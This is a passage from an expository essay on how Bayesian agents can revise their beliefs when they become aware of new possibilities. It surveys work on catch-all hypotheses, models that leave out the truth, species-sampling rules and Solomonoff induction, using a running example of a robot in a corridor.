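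According to the paper, one can interpret the governor as unaware that people might breed snakes. In that case, he could not have prepared the second prior himself. Halpern and colleagues accept this, and describe beliefs conditional on zero-probability events as the analyst's account of how the agent will behave, not as beliefs the agent consciously holds. The analyst has already specified everything the agent can discover.

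Halpern and colleagues can define the updated system only if at least one model on the original list allows the observation. If the corridor has seven cells, five moves right from the left end will produce a reading of "neither", which none of the robot's three models allows. A conditional probability system can therefore give positive probability to a listed possibility that started at zero, like the doctors' link between water and fever, but it can't add one that was missing from the list, like Columbus's continent.

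### Can one space contain what an agent is unaware of?

If a modeller adds cell 5 to the robot's state space and gives it a probability of zero, the model represents a robot that is certain it is not in cell 5. The actual robot has no opinion on the matter, so representing its unawareness takes more than a zero probability. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, asked whether an ordinary state space could represent unawareness at all.

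Their framework concerns knowledge rather than probability. For each event E, K(E) is the set of states in which the agent knows E, and U(E) is the set in which the agent is unaware of E. Both are themselves events, so one can ask whether the agent knows that it knows something, or is aware of being unaware. One of their examples is a person who commissions a house without foreseeing that city regulations might forbid the planned driveway. Let E be the event that the regulations forbid it. Dekel and colleagues make three assumptions about unawareness:

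- Plausibility: if the owner is unaware of E, the owner does not know E, and does not know that they do not know it.
- KU introspection: the owner never knows that they are unaware of E in particular.
- AU introspection: if the owner is unaware of E, the owner is also unaware of being unaware of E.

Someone can know in general that they have overlooked something. KU introspection only denies that they can know exactly what it is.

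These assumptions alone imply that an owner who overlooks the regulations does not know even a trivial truth such as "either it will rain or it won't". Let N be the event that the owner does not know that they are unaware of E. By KU introspection, N is true in every state, so N is the whole state space. Now take a state in which the owner is unaware of E. By AU introspection, the owner is also unaware of U(E). Plausibility, applied to U(E), then implies that the owner does not know N. A trivial truth also holds in every state, so it is the same event as N, and the owner does not know it either.

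Dekel and colleagues show that any one of three common assumptions about knowledge then rules out a useful model of unawareness:

| Further assumption | Result |
|---|---|
| The agent always knows trivial truths | The agent is never unaware of anything |
| An agent that knows something also knows whatever it implies | An agent that is unaware of anything knows nothing |
| An agent that is aware of anything knows trivial truths | An agent that is unaware of anything is unaware of everything and knows nothing |

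Part of the problem is that a state space identifies a proposition with the set of states in which it is true. Dekel and colleagues illustrate this with an altered Sherlock Holmes story. If a man breaks in, a dog barks. If a dog breaks in, a cat howls. If nobody breaks in, both animals are silent, and Watson draws no conclusion from the silence. Earlier economists had proposed that in this last state, Watson is unaware of the possibility of a human intruder. But then the events "Watson is unaware of a human intruder" and "nobody broke in" contain the same single state, so the model must treat them as the same event. Since Watson is aware that there might be no intruder, the model implies that he is aware of his own unawareness.

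The theorem therefore depends on two features of what Dekel and colleagues call a standard model: an agent's attitude to a proposition depends only on the states in which it is true, and every proposition is either true or false in every state. They suggest giving up the second feature, since the states an agent has in mind should not assign truth values to propositions about things it has never considered. The lattice of Heifetz and colleagues does this by using separate, less expressive spaces.

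Fritz and Lederman (2016), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, argue that Dekel and colleagues' theorem does not justify their paper's title. Some states in a model represent situations the modeller wants to describe, while others only help specify what the agent does not know. Dekel and colleagues impose their three assumptions on every state. Fritz and Lederman impose them only on the states that represent real situations, and they construct a standard three-state model in which an agent is unaware of one thing without being unaware of everything. They also argue that some of the other states must violate the assumptions. To represent an agent as not knowing something, a model usually includes a state in which that thing is false, which here is a state in which the agent knows what it is unaware of in the real situation. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* instead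 rejects the half of Plausibility which implies that an agent unaware of E does not know that it does not know E.

Fritz and Lederman also prove an impossibility result that needs only a single state. Assume that anyone aware of "not p" is aware of p, and that anyone aware of "p and q" is aware of both p and q. If an agent is aware of some event E, they are also aware of the trivial truth, because E is the same set as "E and the trivial truth". The trivial truth is the negation of the impossible event, so the agent is aware of the impossible event too. The impossible event is the same set as "the impossible event and F" for any event F, so the agent is aware of every event.

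Fritz and Lederman avoid this conclusion for some kinds of awareness by denying that awareness of "p and q" always brings awareness of each part. They distinguish between attending to something, having the concepts to think of it, and being able to process it. A detective who overlooks a dog's silence has the concepts to think about it, but the robot has no concept of a fifth cell. It is hard to see how an agent could have the concepts for "p and q" but not for p. The single-state result therefore still looks damaging for unawareness that comes from lacking a concept, even if the original theorem was stated too broadly.

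### Bets on an incomplete list

Conditioning can't settle what the robot should believe about a fifth cell, but the arguments for conditioning might. One of the best known, from the philosopher David Lewis, concerns bets. Suppose the robot thinks it is 50 per cent likely to be in cell 3 given a reading of "neither", but plans to raise that figure to 75 per cent if it gets the reading. A bookmaker who knows the plan can first buy from the robot, for 50p, a bet that pays £1 if the robot is in cell 3 and is cancelled if the reading is not "neither". If the reading is "neither", the bookmaker sells the same bet back for 75p, and the robot loses 25p whichever cell it is in. If the robot also thinks "neither" is 50 per cent likely, the bookmaker can add an even bet of 12.5p that the robot wins if the reading is "neither". The robot then loses 12.5p whatever the sensor reads. No such scheme works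 against a robot that plans to condition.

The bookmaker must know the plan and be able to state the bets in advance. Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, points out that nobody can consciously plan for a particular growth in their own awareness, because thinking about the new possibility makes them aware of it. If a bookmaker asked the robot for odds on cell 5, the question would add cell 5 to the robot's list.

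Pettigrew considers two ways of keeping the idea of a plan. The plan could be an unconscious disposition to respond in a certain way, or a device that other people use to judge the response afterwards. In either case, Lewis's argument still requires the agent's present probabilities to be a weighted average of the ones it might adopt later, but this requirement is weak. Suppose you think Jan is equally likely to be on the political left or right. You might be disposed to lower your probability for the left to 5/12 if you discover a distinction within the left, and to raise it to 7/12 if you discover one within the right. Neither change has any obvious justification, but they average out to 1/2, so the plan passes. If other people judge only the change you actually made, they can always imagine another that would have balanced it.

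*The diachronic Bayesian* (2023) proves a similar result about a forecaster who announces new probabilities each day but no rule for choosing them. If the forecaster always gives every possible sequence of outcomes some probability, the whole series of forecasts could have come from conditioning in some larger probability space. For example, if the forecaster's probability of rain jumps from 50 to 90 per cent for no apparent reason, we can imagine that the forecaster conditioned on a hidden signal that was equally likely to move it to 90 or to 10.

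This is consistent with the claim that conditioning can't produce a change of ontology, because that claim concerns the space an agent has when the evidence arrives. An observer can describe even an unexplained jump as conditioning, but the observer builds the larger space after seeing the forecasts. The hidden signal doesn't help the agent decide what to believe next.

Pettigrew examines six arguments for conditioning, none of which establishes what probabilities an agent should adopt after an expansion. Some use the agent's prior to calculate the expected value of an updating plan. These fail when awareness grows, because the old possibilities do not specify which new ones the agent will think of. Two others use the old prior to choose the new probabilities directly. They imply that after a refinement, the agent should keep its old probability for each proposition it had already considered.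 They do not support any particular choice after an expansion, because the old possibilities no longer cover every case.

A betting argument counts against keeping your old probabilities when you notice a new possibility. Suppose you gave a probability of 1/3 to each of "Jan is a liberal", "Jan is a centrist" and "Jan is a conservative", and then realise that Jan could be a leftist. If you kept those probabilities, you would be willing to pay £1 for each of three bets, one on each original position, with each bet paying £3 if it wins. If Jan holds any of those three positions, you break even. If Jan is a leftist, you lose £3. You can lose money but can't gain any, and the only way to avoid this is to stop being certain that Jan holds one of the original three positions.

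### Learning when the truth is missing

An agent may go on conditioning indefinitely if its list of possibilities never strictly rules out what it sees. Halpern and colleagues imagine a tribe that performs a ritual before dawn every day, believing that otherwise the sun would not rise. The sun rises every day, as the tribe's model predicts. The tribe could discover its mistake only by skipping the ritual, which its model gives it a strong reason not to do.

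More often, a wrong model predicts badly but not impossibly. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied what happens to an agent's probabilities as such evidence accumulates. If the truth is on the list, then under standard conditions the probability piles up on it. If the truth is missing, Berk showed that, under certain conditions, the probability ends up confined to a particular set of hypotheses, which may have more than one member. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, show for a broad class of models that probability gathers around the available hypotheses that are closest to the truth. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a true distribution p and a hypothesis q is

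D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) · log(p(x) / q(x)).

A hypothesis's divergence from the truth is the average amount, per observation, by which the log probability under the true distribution exceeds the log probability under the hypothesis. When an agent conditions on independent observations, each one shifts the log odds between two hypotheses by, on average, the difference between their divergences. Even a small difference adds up, so the closer hypothesis eventually has nearly all the probability the two share.

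The robot with the error allowance shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the programmer lets the robot learn the failure rate instead of fixing it at 1 per cent, starting from a prior spread over all rates from 0 to 1. The corridor still has five cells and the motors still never fail, so every crossing takes exactly four moves. In a four-cell corridor with failure rate f, the probability of taking exactly four moves is 3f(1 − f)³, since one of the first three moves must fail and the other three moves must succeed. This probability is highest when f = 1/4, so after many crossings the robot becomes practically certain that its motors fail a quarter of the time.

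Even then, the model fits poorly. It gives a probability of only 81/256, about 32 per cent, to what happens on every crossing. It also implies that 42 per cent of crossings take just three moves, but none does. A five-cell model with perfect motors would predict every crossing correctly, but the robot doesn't have that model.

When two hypotheses are equally far from the truth, the agent may never settle on either, and Berk gives an example in which the probabilities do not converge at all. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 75 per cent of the time or 25 per cent. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by 3, and each tail divides them by 3, so the odds depend only on how far heads are ahead of tails. A lead of four heads makes the agent almost 99 per cent confident that the coin lands heads 75 per cent of the time.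 Because the coin is fair, heads and tails will each take the lead infinitely often, and the agent will swing between near-certainty in one false hypothesis and near-certainty in the other.

An agent that acts on its beliefs can cause such swings itself. In another example from Halpern and colleagues, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions, left and right, and each choice either pays 1 or pays nothing. The agent considers two models, and neither is correct:

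| | Chance that left pays | Chance that right pays |
|---|---|---|
| "Right is better" model | 50% | 75% |
| "Left is better" model | 75% | 50% |
| Truth | 50% | 50% |

Suppose the agent starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the "right is better" model, so it chooses right. Each payment multiplies those odds by 0.75/0.5 = 1.5, and each failure multiplies them by 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. Right actually pays half the time, so payments and failures are about equally common, and one of each multiplies the odds by 0.75. After eight payments and eight failures, the odds have dropped from 9 to about 0.9, so the agent slightly prefers the "left is better" model and switches to left. But left also pays only half the time, as the "right is better" model predicts, so the odds start to move back toward that model.

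Halpern and colleagues show that the agent will keep switching forever. Both models give every sequence of payments and failures a positive probability, so the agent never has to divide by zero when it updates. If the correct model had been on the list with even a tiny positive probability, it would eventually have become more probable than the other two, because following either model's recommendation lowers that model's probability relative to the correct one.

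The agent could see from its own records that it is paid less often than it expects. When it thinks both models equally likely, it expects either action to pay 62.5 per cent of the time, and when it leans towards one model, it expects the favoured action to pay more often than that. In the long run, it is paid 50 per cent of the time. Conditioning uses each payment to compare the two models but does not test whether both predict badly, so the agent would need a separate rule for deciding when to abandon its list of models.

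## Whether a catch-all hypothesis keeps the space fixed

A list of possibilities cannot leave out the truth if its last entry is "something else". The person with the wrapped book could divide their belief among "a novel", "a collection of poems" and "something else", and a physicist could add "none of these theories" to a list of theories. Philosophers call such an entry a catch-all, the proposition that none of the explicitly formulated hypotheses is true. If the catch-all were on the list from the start, thinking of "short stories" later would split "something else" into "short stories" and the remaining possibilities, which would refine the original space rather than expand it.

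### Room for theories that nobody has proposed

In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony suggested a catch-all hypothesis so that scientists who reason with probabilities would stay open to theories nobody had yet put forward. He did not want them to assign it a probability. In his view, each investigation sets up its own "local" universe of discourse, and scientists calculate probabilities only within it.

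Ten years later, Glymour (1980) pointed out a difficulty with evidence that a scientist already has. Once E is certain, P(E) = 1, so for any theory T

P(T | E) = P(T and E) / P(E) = P(T).

The known evidence E therefore cannot raise the probability of a theory proposed later, although scientists often count known facts in a new theory's favour. The other half of the difficulty is the problem of new theories, which the philosopher John Earman stressed in 1992. A new theory needs a probability before anyone can ask how well the old facts support it, and the old distribution does not supply one.

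Earman considered whether a catch-all could supply a new theory's initial probability. On this proposal, scientists "shave off" probability from the catch-all for each new theory, and the older theories keep theirs. Suppose the catch-all starts at 0.1 and each new theory takes half of what remains. The first gets 0.05 and the second 0.025, while the tenth gets about 0.0001 merely because someone thought of it late. Earman feared that a good theory might start so low that it had little chance of catching up. He also thought that shaving off poorly described scientific revolutions, which bring in radically new theories.

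Salmon raised a deeper objection in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science* (1990). To update on evidence, an agent needs to know how probable each hypothesis makes that evidence (the hypothesis's likelihood). An ordinary theory gives some guidance on this. But the catch-all is the hypothesis that the truth is one of the theories we are not taking seriously, including those nobody has thought of, and Salmon saw no reliable way to work out how probable that makes any piece of evidence.

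*New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) gives an example that can show how much depends on the missing number. A food inspector orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each for salmonella. She assumes that her test strips are perfect, that a careful kitchen infects 1 per cent of its dishes and that a careless kitchen infects 20 per cent. All five tests are positive, which has a probability of 0.01⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰ if the kitchen is careful and 0.2⁵ = 0.00032 if it is careless.

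Now suppose the inspector began with 0.45 for each kind of kitchen and 0.1 for a catch-all. Write x for the probability of five positives if the catch-all is true. The catch-all's new probability is

0.1x / (0.1x + 0.45 · 0.00032 + 0.45 · 10⁻¹⁰).

| Value of x | New probability of the catch-all |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.7% |
| 0.0001 | 6.5% |
| 0.000001 | 0.07% |

The inspector could end up almost certain either that she has overlooked something or that she hasn't, depending on a number she has no basis for choosing. Salmon's remedy was to compare theories only with one another. The results are 3.2 million times as probable if the kitchen is careless as they are if it is careful, whatever x is.

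A crude guess at the likelihood is sometimes good enough. Suppose the robot gives 0.99 to its four-cell model with the 1 per cent error allowance and 0.01 to "some other layout", and that under this catch-all it treats the three readings as equally likely every time. Each crossing of the real, five-cell corridor produces "neither" and then "right end". The four-cell model gives this pair a probability of about 0.029, as before, while the catch-all gives it 1/3 · 1/3 = 1/9. Each crossing therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the catch-all by about 3.8, and after four crossings those odds are about two to one.

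The robot now doubts its model, which it could not do when the four-cell model was the only one on its list. But the catch-all contains no cells, so it does not help the robot work out where it is or which way to go. Spreading probability evenly over the readings also works only because the sensor has so few of them. With a camera that could return millions of different images, each image would get almost no probability, and many badly wrong models would still give the observed images a higher probability than the catch-all does.

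### Leaving the number blank

Wenmackers and Romeijn accept that nobody can put a sensible number on the catch-all, and their theory, which they call open-minded Bayesianism, doesn't require one. In its "vocal" form, the catch-all has a prior τ and a likelihood x, but these remain symbols without values. The explicit hypotheses share the remaining 1 − τ. In the "silent" form, the agent drops the symbols and makes every probability conditional on the truth being among the explicit hypotheses.

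Scientists often leave out the catch-all without noticing. *The "catch-all" factor* (Barnard, 2015) gives the example of measuring californium's melting point. An experimenter can use Bayes' theorem to get a distribution for the melting point from thermometer readings, but only by assuming that californium has one. The distribution doesn't account for the possibility that californium might turn straight into vapour or soften gradually like glass.

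Wenmackers and Romeijn recommend the silent form for everyday work and the vocal form for the moments when a new hypothesis comes up. The inspector has such a moment after her fifth positive test, when it strikes her that the strips may be contaminated, in which case every test would be positive. She splits the catch-all's prior in two:

τ = P(contaminated strips) + τ′,

where τ′ belongs to the new, smaller catch-all. She then works out what the five tests would have done to the new hypothesis if she had considered it from the beginning. If she gives all three explicit hypotheses equal priors, contaminated strips come out 1 / 0.00032 = 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen. On the assumption that one of the three is true, their probability is 99.97 per cent. The old evidence has supported a new theory, which Glymour's formula seemed to forbid, and the inspector has not had to order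 a sixth dish.

This procedure uses conditioning for evidence and a separate rule for new hypotheses, which leaves the ratio between the two kinds of kitchen at 3.2 million to one. Earman's worry about shrinking priors does not arise, because τ has no value for new hypotheses to use up. Wenmackers and Romeijn concede that the worry returns once anyone assigns τ a value.

They also concede that their inspector learns only what to believe assuming the truth is on her list. That is awkward if she has to decide whether to close the restaurant, because any expected utility would depend on the unknown τ and x. She could calculate it only by ignoring the catch-all or by guessing their values.

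Another risk of setting a prior after the results are in is that a hypothesis can be made to fit them. The hypothesis "this kitchen infects exactly the first five dishes of any order" also gives the five positives a probability of 1. With an equal prior, it would be just as probable as contaminated strips, and after a sixth test someone could invent a rival that fits all six. The inspector needs a reason from outside the update to give such inventions a much lower prior. Wenmackers and Romeijn suggest using base rates or other objective information, perhaps how often strips are contaminated.

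Wenmackers and Romeijn give their catch-all a more exact meaning than "something else" usually has. They fix the possible test results in advance and treat a hypothesis as a set of probability distributions over those results. The catch-all is then the set of all distributions that no explicit hypothesis covers. For the inspector, it contains all the other rules that could generate sequences of positive and negative tests. It is well defined because the list of possible results never changes. Wenmackers and Romeijn set aside changes to that list, which they consider generally more radical.

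On this approach, the robot's catch-all would contain the five-cell model, but only as a rule for producing sensor readings. Two models that predict the same readings after the same moves would count as one hypothesis, even if they described different corridors. That is enough to predict readings, but not to work out what has become of cell 4, where the robot wants to stand.

### De Canson's defence

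In *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, Romanovskiy (2022) agrees that the catch-all should have no definite prior or likelihood, and prefers Wenmackers and Romeijn's version to its rivals. He also argues that nobody has shown that an agent must always include a catch-all. De Canson takes the opposite view on both points.

De Canson defends what the paper calls orthodox Bayesianism. An orthodox Bayesian holds that rational degrees of belief obey the probability axioms and change by conditioning on evidence. The orthodox Bayesian also takes the whole space of possibilities to represent what is necessarily true. Since necessary truths do not change, the whole space cannot grow. De Canson sets out the case against this position in four steps:

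1. Orthodox Bayesianism must account for lateral awareness growth, as when someone thinks of short stories after considering only novels and poems.
2. To do so, it needs catch-all propositions.
3. We must reject any approach that needs catch-all propositions.
4. So we must reject orthodox Bayesianism.

De Canson accepts the second step but argues against the third. Supporters of the third step argue that we don't understand what a catch-all says, that we can't judge the probability of what we don't understand, and that a theory should not rely on such propositions.

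De Canson replies that one can know a lot about a proposition without being able to state its content. If the book came from a lover of experimental literature, the recipient has good reason to think it is less conventional than a novel or a collection of poems. Physicists who know how many successful theories their predecessors abandoned may have good reason to think that nobody has formulated the true theory yet.

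It is also hard to define what it takes to understand a proposition in a way that excludes only catch-alls. The recipient could recognise a book that is neither a novel nor poetry, and could point to one on a shelf. They can't list every such book, but they can't list every novel either. Someone with no training in physics may have heard of supersymmetry and quantum gravity and understand neither of them any better than "some other theory". Many ordinary propositions are also hard to assess, and a rule against all such propositions would exclude much of what Bayesians want to study.

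These replies work better for the prior than for the likelihood. A long record of abandoned theories may justify a high probability for "some theory nobody has formulated", but a physicist cannot use it to work out how probable that theory makes the result of tomorrow's experiment. De Canson answers that the relation between evidence and ordinary hypotheses can be just as unclear, so the difference is one of degree. That is true, but the difference is large in the inspector's case, because she has exact likelihoods for both kinds of kitchen and none for the catch-all.

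De Canson has another argument, which does not depend on anyone's awareness growing. If the recipient entertains "a novel" and "poems", the usual rules for combining propositions mean that they also entertain "neither a novel nor poems". They entertain this catch-all whether or not they ever think of short stories, just as anyone who entertains "it will rain" also entertains "it will not rain". The formal theory represents only the logical relations between propositions, so it cannot distinguish catch-alls from other propositions.

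This leads to what de Canson calls the refinement view. The recipient starts with three basic possibilities: novel, poems and other. When short stories come to mind, "other" splits into "short stories" and "still other", just as "poems" splits when the recipient learns to tell verse from prose. The space stays the same, and the recipient only becomes able to distinguish more possibilities within it. De Canson mentions, but does not require, David Lewis's reading of probabilities, on which the points of the space are possible worlds. On that reading, the space always included worlds where the parcel contains short stories, but the recipient had not yet distinguished them from worlds where it contains cookery books.

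Steele and Stefánsson admit that a model on which all awareness growth is refinement would be far more elegant than theirs. They mainly doubt that the agent can make sense of the catch-all. "Everything else" means whatever remains after removing the possibilities the agent can describe, so understanding it seems to require a grasp of the total they are removed from. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that an agent has access to such a total, or even that the idea of one is coherent. Proposals that give the catch-all more structure, such as a fixed hierarchy of abstract theory types, avoid this problem but restrict what the agent can later come to think of.

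De Canson takes "not a novel" to cover everything in the space of all possibilities except novels, while Steele and Stefánsson take it to cover everything on the agent's present list except novels. If the list contains only novels and poems, then on their reading "not a novel" covers just the poems, and "neither a novel nor poems" is a contradiction until the list changes. Steele and Stefánsson allow that an agent may entertain a catch-all and give it a positive probability, but deny that rationality clearly requires this. They think a model of belief should not settle such a question by how it defines the space.

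De Canson's account has one acknowledged exception, the agent who sincerely believes that the list is complete. Someone convinced that every book is either a novel or poetry does not consider "other" at all, rather than giving it a probability of zero, so they have nothing to split. De Canson treats this as a failure to recognise which propositions are necessary, and so as a case of logical omniscience, the long-standing problem that orthodox theory expects agents to know every logical truth. Even if that excuses the theory, it does not help an agent such as the robot with only the four-cell model, which will have no catch-all unless its programmer adds one.

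### Splitting "other"

Suppose the recipient gives "novel" a probability of 0.6, "poems" 0.3 and "other" 0.1, then thinks of short stories. If the total for "other" stays at 0.1, the old probabilities do not determine how it should be divided between "short stories" and "still other", as is true of any refinement. The split could be 0.09 and 0.01, or 0.01 and 0.09.

Conditioning gives no basis for choosing among them either. If the recipient learns that the book is not a novel, the probability of "poems" rises to 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75 and that of "other" to 0.25, but "other" is still undivided.

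The split matters once evidence bears on it. Suppose the giver lets slip that the book is either poems or short stories.

| Short stories | Still other | Probability of short stories after the hint |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 / 0.39 = 23% |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 / 0.35 = 14% |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.01 / 0.31 = 3% |

Three people could agree on every probability before they thought of short stories, then condition correctly on the same evidence, and still end up with these three answers. It is also uncertain whether "other" should keep its 0.1. When the recipient thinks of short stories, they may remember that the giver talks about them constantly and decide that 0.1 was too low. Whether a rational agent may change its mind in this way is part of the dispute over Reverse Bayesianism, the rule that becoming aware of new possibilities should leave the ratios between old probabilities unchanged.

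De Canson's argument concerns whether Bayesian theory can represent awareness growth. The refinement view shows that it can, at least for agents who don't think their lists are complete. It gives a probability function before the change, another after it, and a fixed space that contains both sets of propositions. But conditioning does not take the agent from the first function to the second, because it raises or lowers the probability of "other" as a whole, and something else has to divide that probability. The argument that conditioning cannot reach a proposition outside the agent's collection therefore still holds for "short stories". A catch-all fixes the outer boundary of the space but not the set of propositions about which the agent has opinions.

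### Meeting an unseen species

In one kind of problem, an agent can give exact probabilities to things it has never thought of and learn about them by conditioning alone. Zabell (1992), in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, discusses a naturalist who arrives in new terrain and records each animal that appears. The naturalist expects crows but may meet a giant panda without having known that such animals existed.

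In 1838 the mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed a rule for cases like this, and Zabell describes it with an urn. In the simplest version, the urn starts with one black ball. Each time you draw a coloured ball, you put it back with another of the same colour. Each time you draw the black ball, you put it back with a ball of an entirely new colour. The colours stand for species, and drawing the black ball stands for meeting a new one. After N draws the urn holds N coloured balls and the black one. If the black ball counts for as much as θ coloured balls, the probabilities for the next draw are

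P(a species seen n times) = n / (N + θ)

P(a new species) = θ / (N + θ).

Suppose the naturalist has seen six crows, three foxes and one panda, and θ = 1. The next animal will be a crow with probability 6/11, a fox with probability 3/11, a panda with probability 1/11 and something new with probability 1/11. If it is something new, say a tapir, the naturalist immediately assigns a probability of 1/12 to the following animal being another tapir. The rule already gives this probability, so nobody has to decide how to split the catch-all after the tapir appears.

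The rule works because the naturalist's prior is not about crows or tapirs. It is about which sightings will match one another. Three sightings can fall into only five patterns, all of which the naturalist can list before seeing anything:

| Pattern | Probability when θ = 1 |
|---|---|
| All three the same species | 1/3 |
| Only the first and second the same | 1/6 |
| Only the first and third the same | 1/6 |
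| Only the second and third the same | 1/6 |
| All different | 1/6 |

If the first two animals match, only the first two patterns survive. The probability that the third animal also matches is (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/6) = 2/3, as the urn gives for a species seen twice in two draws. This is ordinary conditioning within a fixed space. The three patterns with one matching pair are equally probable because the naturalist assumes that only the sizes of the groups matter, not the order in which the animals appear. Zabell shows that De Morgan's rule, which looks like a guess, follows from a standard prior over such patterns.

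The naturalist can even learn how much novelty to expect. Suppose the first ten animals belong to ten different species. The probability that the next animal belongs to a new species is still only 1/11 if θ = 1, which seems low, but 1/2 if θ = 10. A naturalist who had divided their belief between these two values would now strongly favour θ = 10, because it makes ten different species in a row more than 100,000 times as probable.

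All this depends on the naturalist's ability to tell whether two animals belong to the same species. According to Zabell, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap saw that a theory could be based on the relation "belongs to the same species as" without a list of species, but he put the project off as too complicated. Such a theory would still have to assume the relation from the start. *Prediction rules for exchangeable sequences related to species sampling* (Hansen and Pitman, 2000) gives a more general treatment with a similar requirement. Each new value may be a surprise, but it comes from a probability distribution over a space that the modeller specifies beforehand.

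Suppose the naturalist finds out that two of the "species" in the notebook are the male and female of a single species. The prior does not cover this discovery, because it changes the record of what the naturalist has already seen. Two sightings entered as different now count as the same, and conditioning cannot restore a pattern that earlier evidence ruled out. The problem would be worse if species turned out to be the wrong way to sort the animals for the naturalist's purpose. The naturalist would then need a new relation, and the probabilities of patterns under the old relation would not determine those under the new one.

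A programmer who is unsure of the corridor's length could give the robot a probability of 1/2 for four cells, 1/4 for five, 1/8 for six and so on without end. If the motors never fail and the robot knows that it started at the left end, then the reading "neither" after three moves right rules out four cells and raises the probability of five to 1/2. Learning that there is a fifth cell is now an ordinary update. But every hypothesis on the list describes a straight row of cells, so the robot would still have no hypothesis for a corridor with a side passage, or for a floor on which its position varies continuously.

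## Whether a prior over all computable worlds keeps the space fixed

A programmer who has listed every length of straight corridor could add side passages, sloping floors and rooms, but would have to stop somewhere. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that spreads belief over every computer program that could generate the agent's observations. One program can simulate a corridor with a fifth cell and another can simulate one with a side passage, so both have positive probability before the robot takes its first step. Discovering either would then be an ordinary update.

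### Weighting programs by length

Solomonoff's basic problem is to predict the next symbol in a long sequence. The symbols are 0 and 1, and two bits are enough to encode any of the robot's three readings. A program here is a computable rule that assigns probabilities to the next symbol based on the earlier ones. In the robot's case, it also takes the robot's moves as input.

Suppose a universal computer, a machine that can run any program, reads coin flips as its code. A program's prior weight is the chance that the first flips spell it out. For a particular 100-bit program, that chance is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and each extra bit halves it. The weights add up to at most 1 as long as no complete program is also the beginning of another.

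Write w(i) for the weight of program i and μᵢ(x) for the probability that it gives to a whole sequence x. The agent's own probability for x is the weighted sum

ξ(x) = Σ w(i) · μᵢ(x).

The agent calculates the probability of a next symbol by dividing its probability for the sequence with that symbol added by its probability for the sequence so far. As Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction*, this amounts to taking a weighted average of the programs' predictions and updating the weights by Bayes' rule after each symbol.

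The main result about this mixture concerns its loss. If a predictor gave probability p to the symbol that then appeared, its loss on that symbol is −log₂ p bits. A probability of 1 costs nothing, 1/2 costs one bit and 1/4 costs two. The total loss on a sequence x is −log₂ of the probability that the predictor gave to x as a whole. Since ξ(x) is a sum that contains the term w(i) · μᵢ(x), and no term is negative,

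ξ(x) ≥ w(i) · μᵢ(x), so

−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ μᵢ(x) − log₂ w(i).

For a 100-bit program, the last term is 100, so the mixture's total loss can exceed that program's by at most 100 bits, however long the sequence is. Over a million symbols, that averages at most 0.0001 bits per symbol.

If the 100-bit program predicts every symbol with certainty, its loss is zero and the mixture's is at most 100 bits. The mixture can then give the correct symbol a probability of 1/2 or less no more than 100 times, because each time adds at least one bit to its loss. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* likewise bounds the number of errors in a deterministic world by that world's complexity in bits.

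The proof does not depend on where the sequence came from, so the world does not have to be computable. If the readings come from a process that no program can reproduce, the mixture will still predict them almost as well as the best program does, although even that program may predict them badly. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare the programs to experts. The agent starts with some trust in each expert and shifts it towards those that predict well. They apply this comparison to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an agent that uses such a prior to choose its actions. In their view, AIXI assumes that all possible algorithms are computable, not that the world is.

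A second result assumes that one of the programs is the actual source of the sequence. The mixture's predictions then converge, with probability 1, to that program's probabilities. Without this assumption, only the comparison with the other programs holds.

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that Solomonoff's prior also "formally" solves the problem of new theories, which troubled Earman. A hypothesis gets a prior weight based on the length of its shortest description, regardless of when someone thinks of it, and one can then update that weight on all the old evidence. The rule also gives a low prior weight to many theories that people make up to fit the data. A program that just stores 1,000 patternless bits has to be about 1,000 bits long, so it starts with a weight of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The food inspector needed a reason like this to give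 contrived hypotheses a low prior.

### Two programs for one corridor

Suppose the four-cell program is two bits shorter than the five-cell program, so it has four times the prior weight. If we ignore all other programs, the robot gives these two probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. In both programs, each move fails 1 per cent of the time. The robot starts at the left end, moves right three times and reads "neither", then moves right once more and reads "right end".

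The four-cell program gives these readings a probability of about 0.029, as before, because one of the first three moves must have failed. In a five-cell corridor, all four moves must succeed, which has a probability of 0.99⁴.

| | Four cells | Five cells |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Probability of the two readings | 0.029 | 0.961 |
| New probability | 0.108 | 0.892 |

The readings are 33 times as probable with five cells as with four. They move the odds from 4 to 1 in favour of four cells to about 8 to 1 (33/4) in favour of five. A second crossing of the same kind raises the odds to about 272 to 1.

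A robot with only the four-cell model attributed crossings like these to failed moves, however many it made. With a prior over all computable worlds, a single crossing is enough to change which description the robot prefers. The new description has different cells, but it comes from the same list of programs, so the apparent change of ontology is in this case an ordinary update from one hypothesis to another.

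The loss bound also holds in this small case. The five-cell program has a prior probability of 0.2, so the robot's total loss can exceed the program's by at most −log₂ 0.2 = 2.32 bits. The first crossing accounts for 2.16 of those bits, so all later crossings together can add at most 0.16 bits of extra loss.

The two-bit difference was an assumption, and the true figure depends on the programming language. Any program for one universal machine can be translated for another by adding a fixed amount of code, so the lengths of the shortest programs on the two machines differ by at most a constant. But that constant can be arbitrarily large. On a machine where the four-cell program is 20 bits shorter than the five-cell program, the robot would start with odds of about a million to one against five cells and would need four crossings to make the odds roughly even. Enough evidence will eventually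 outweigh the initial odds, but how long that takes depends on the language.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

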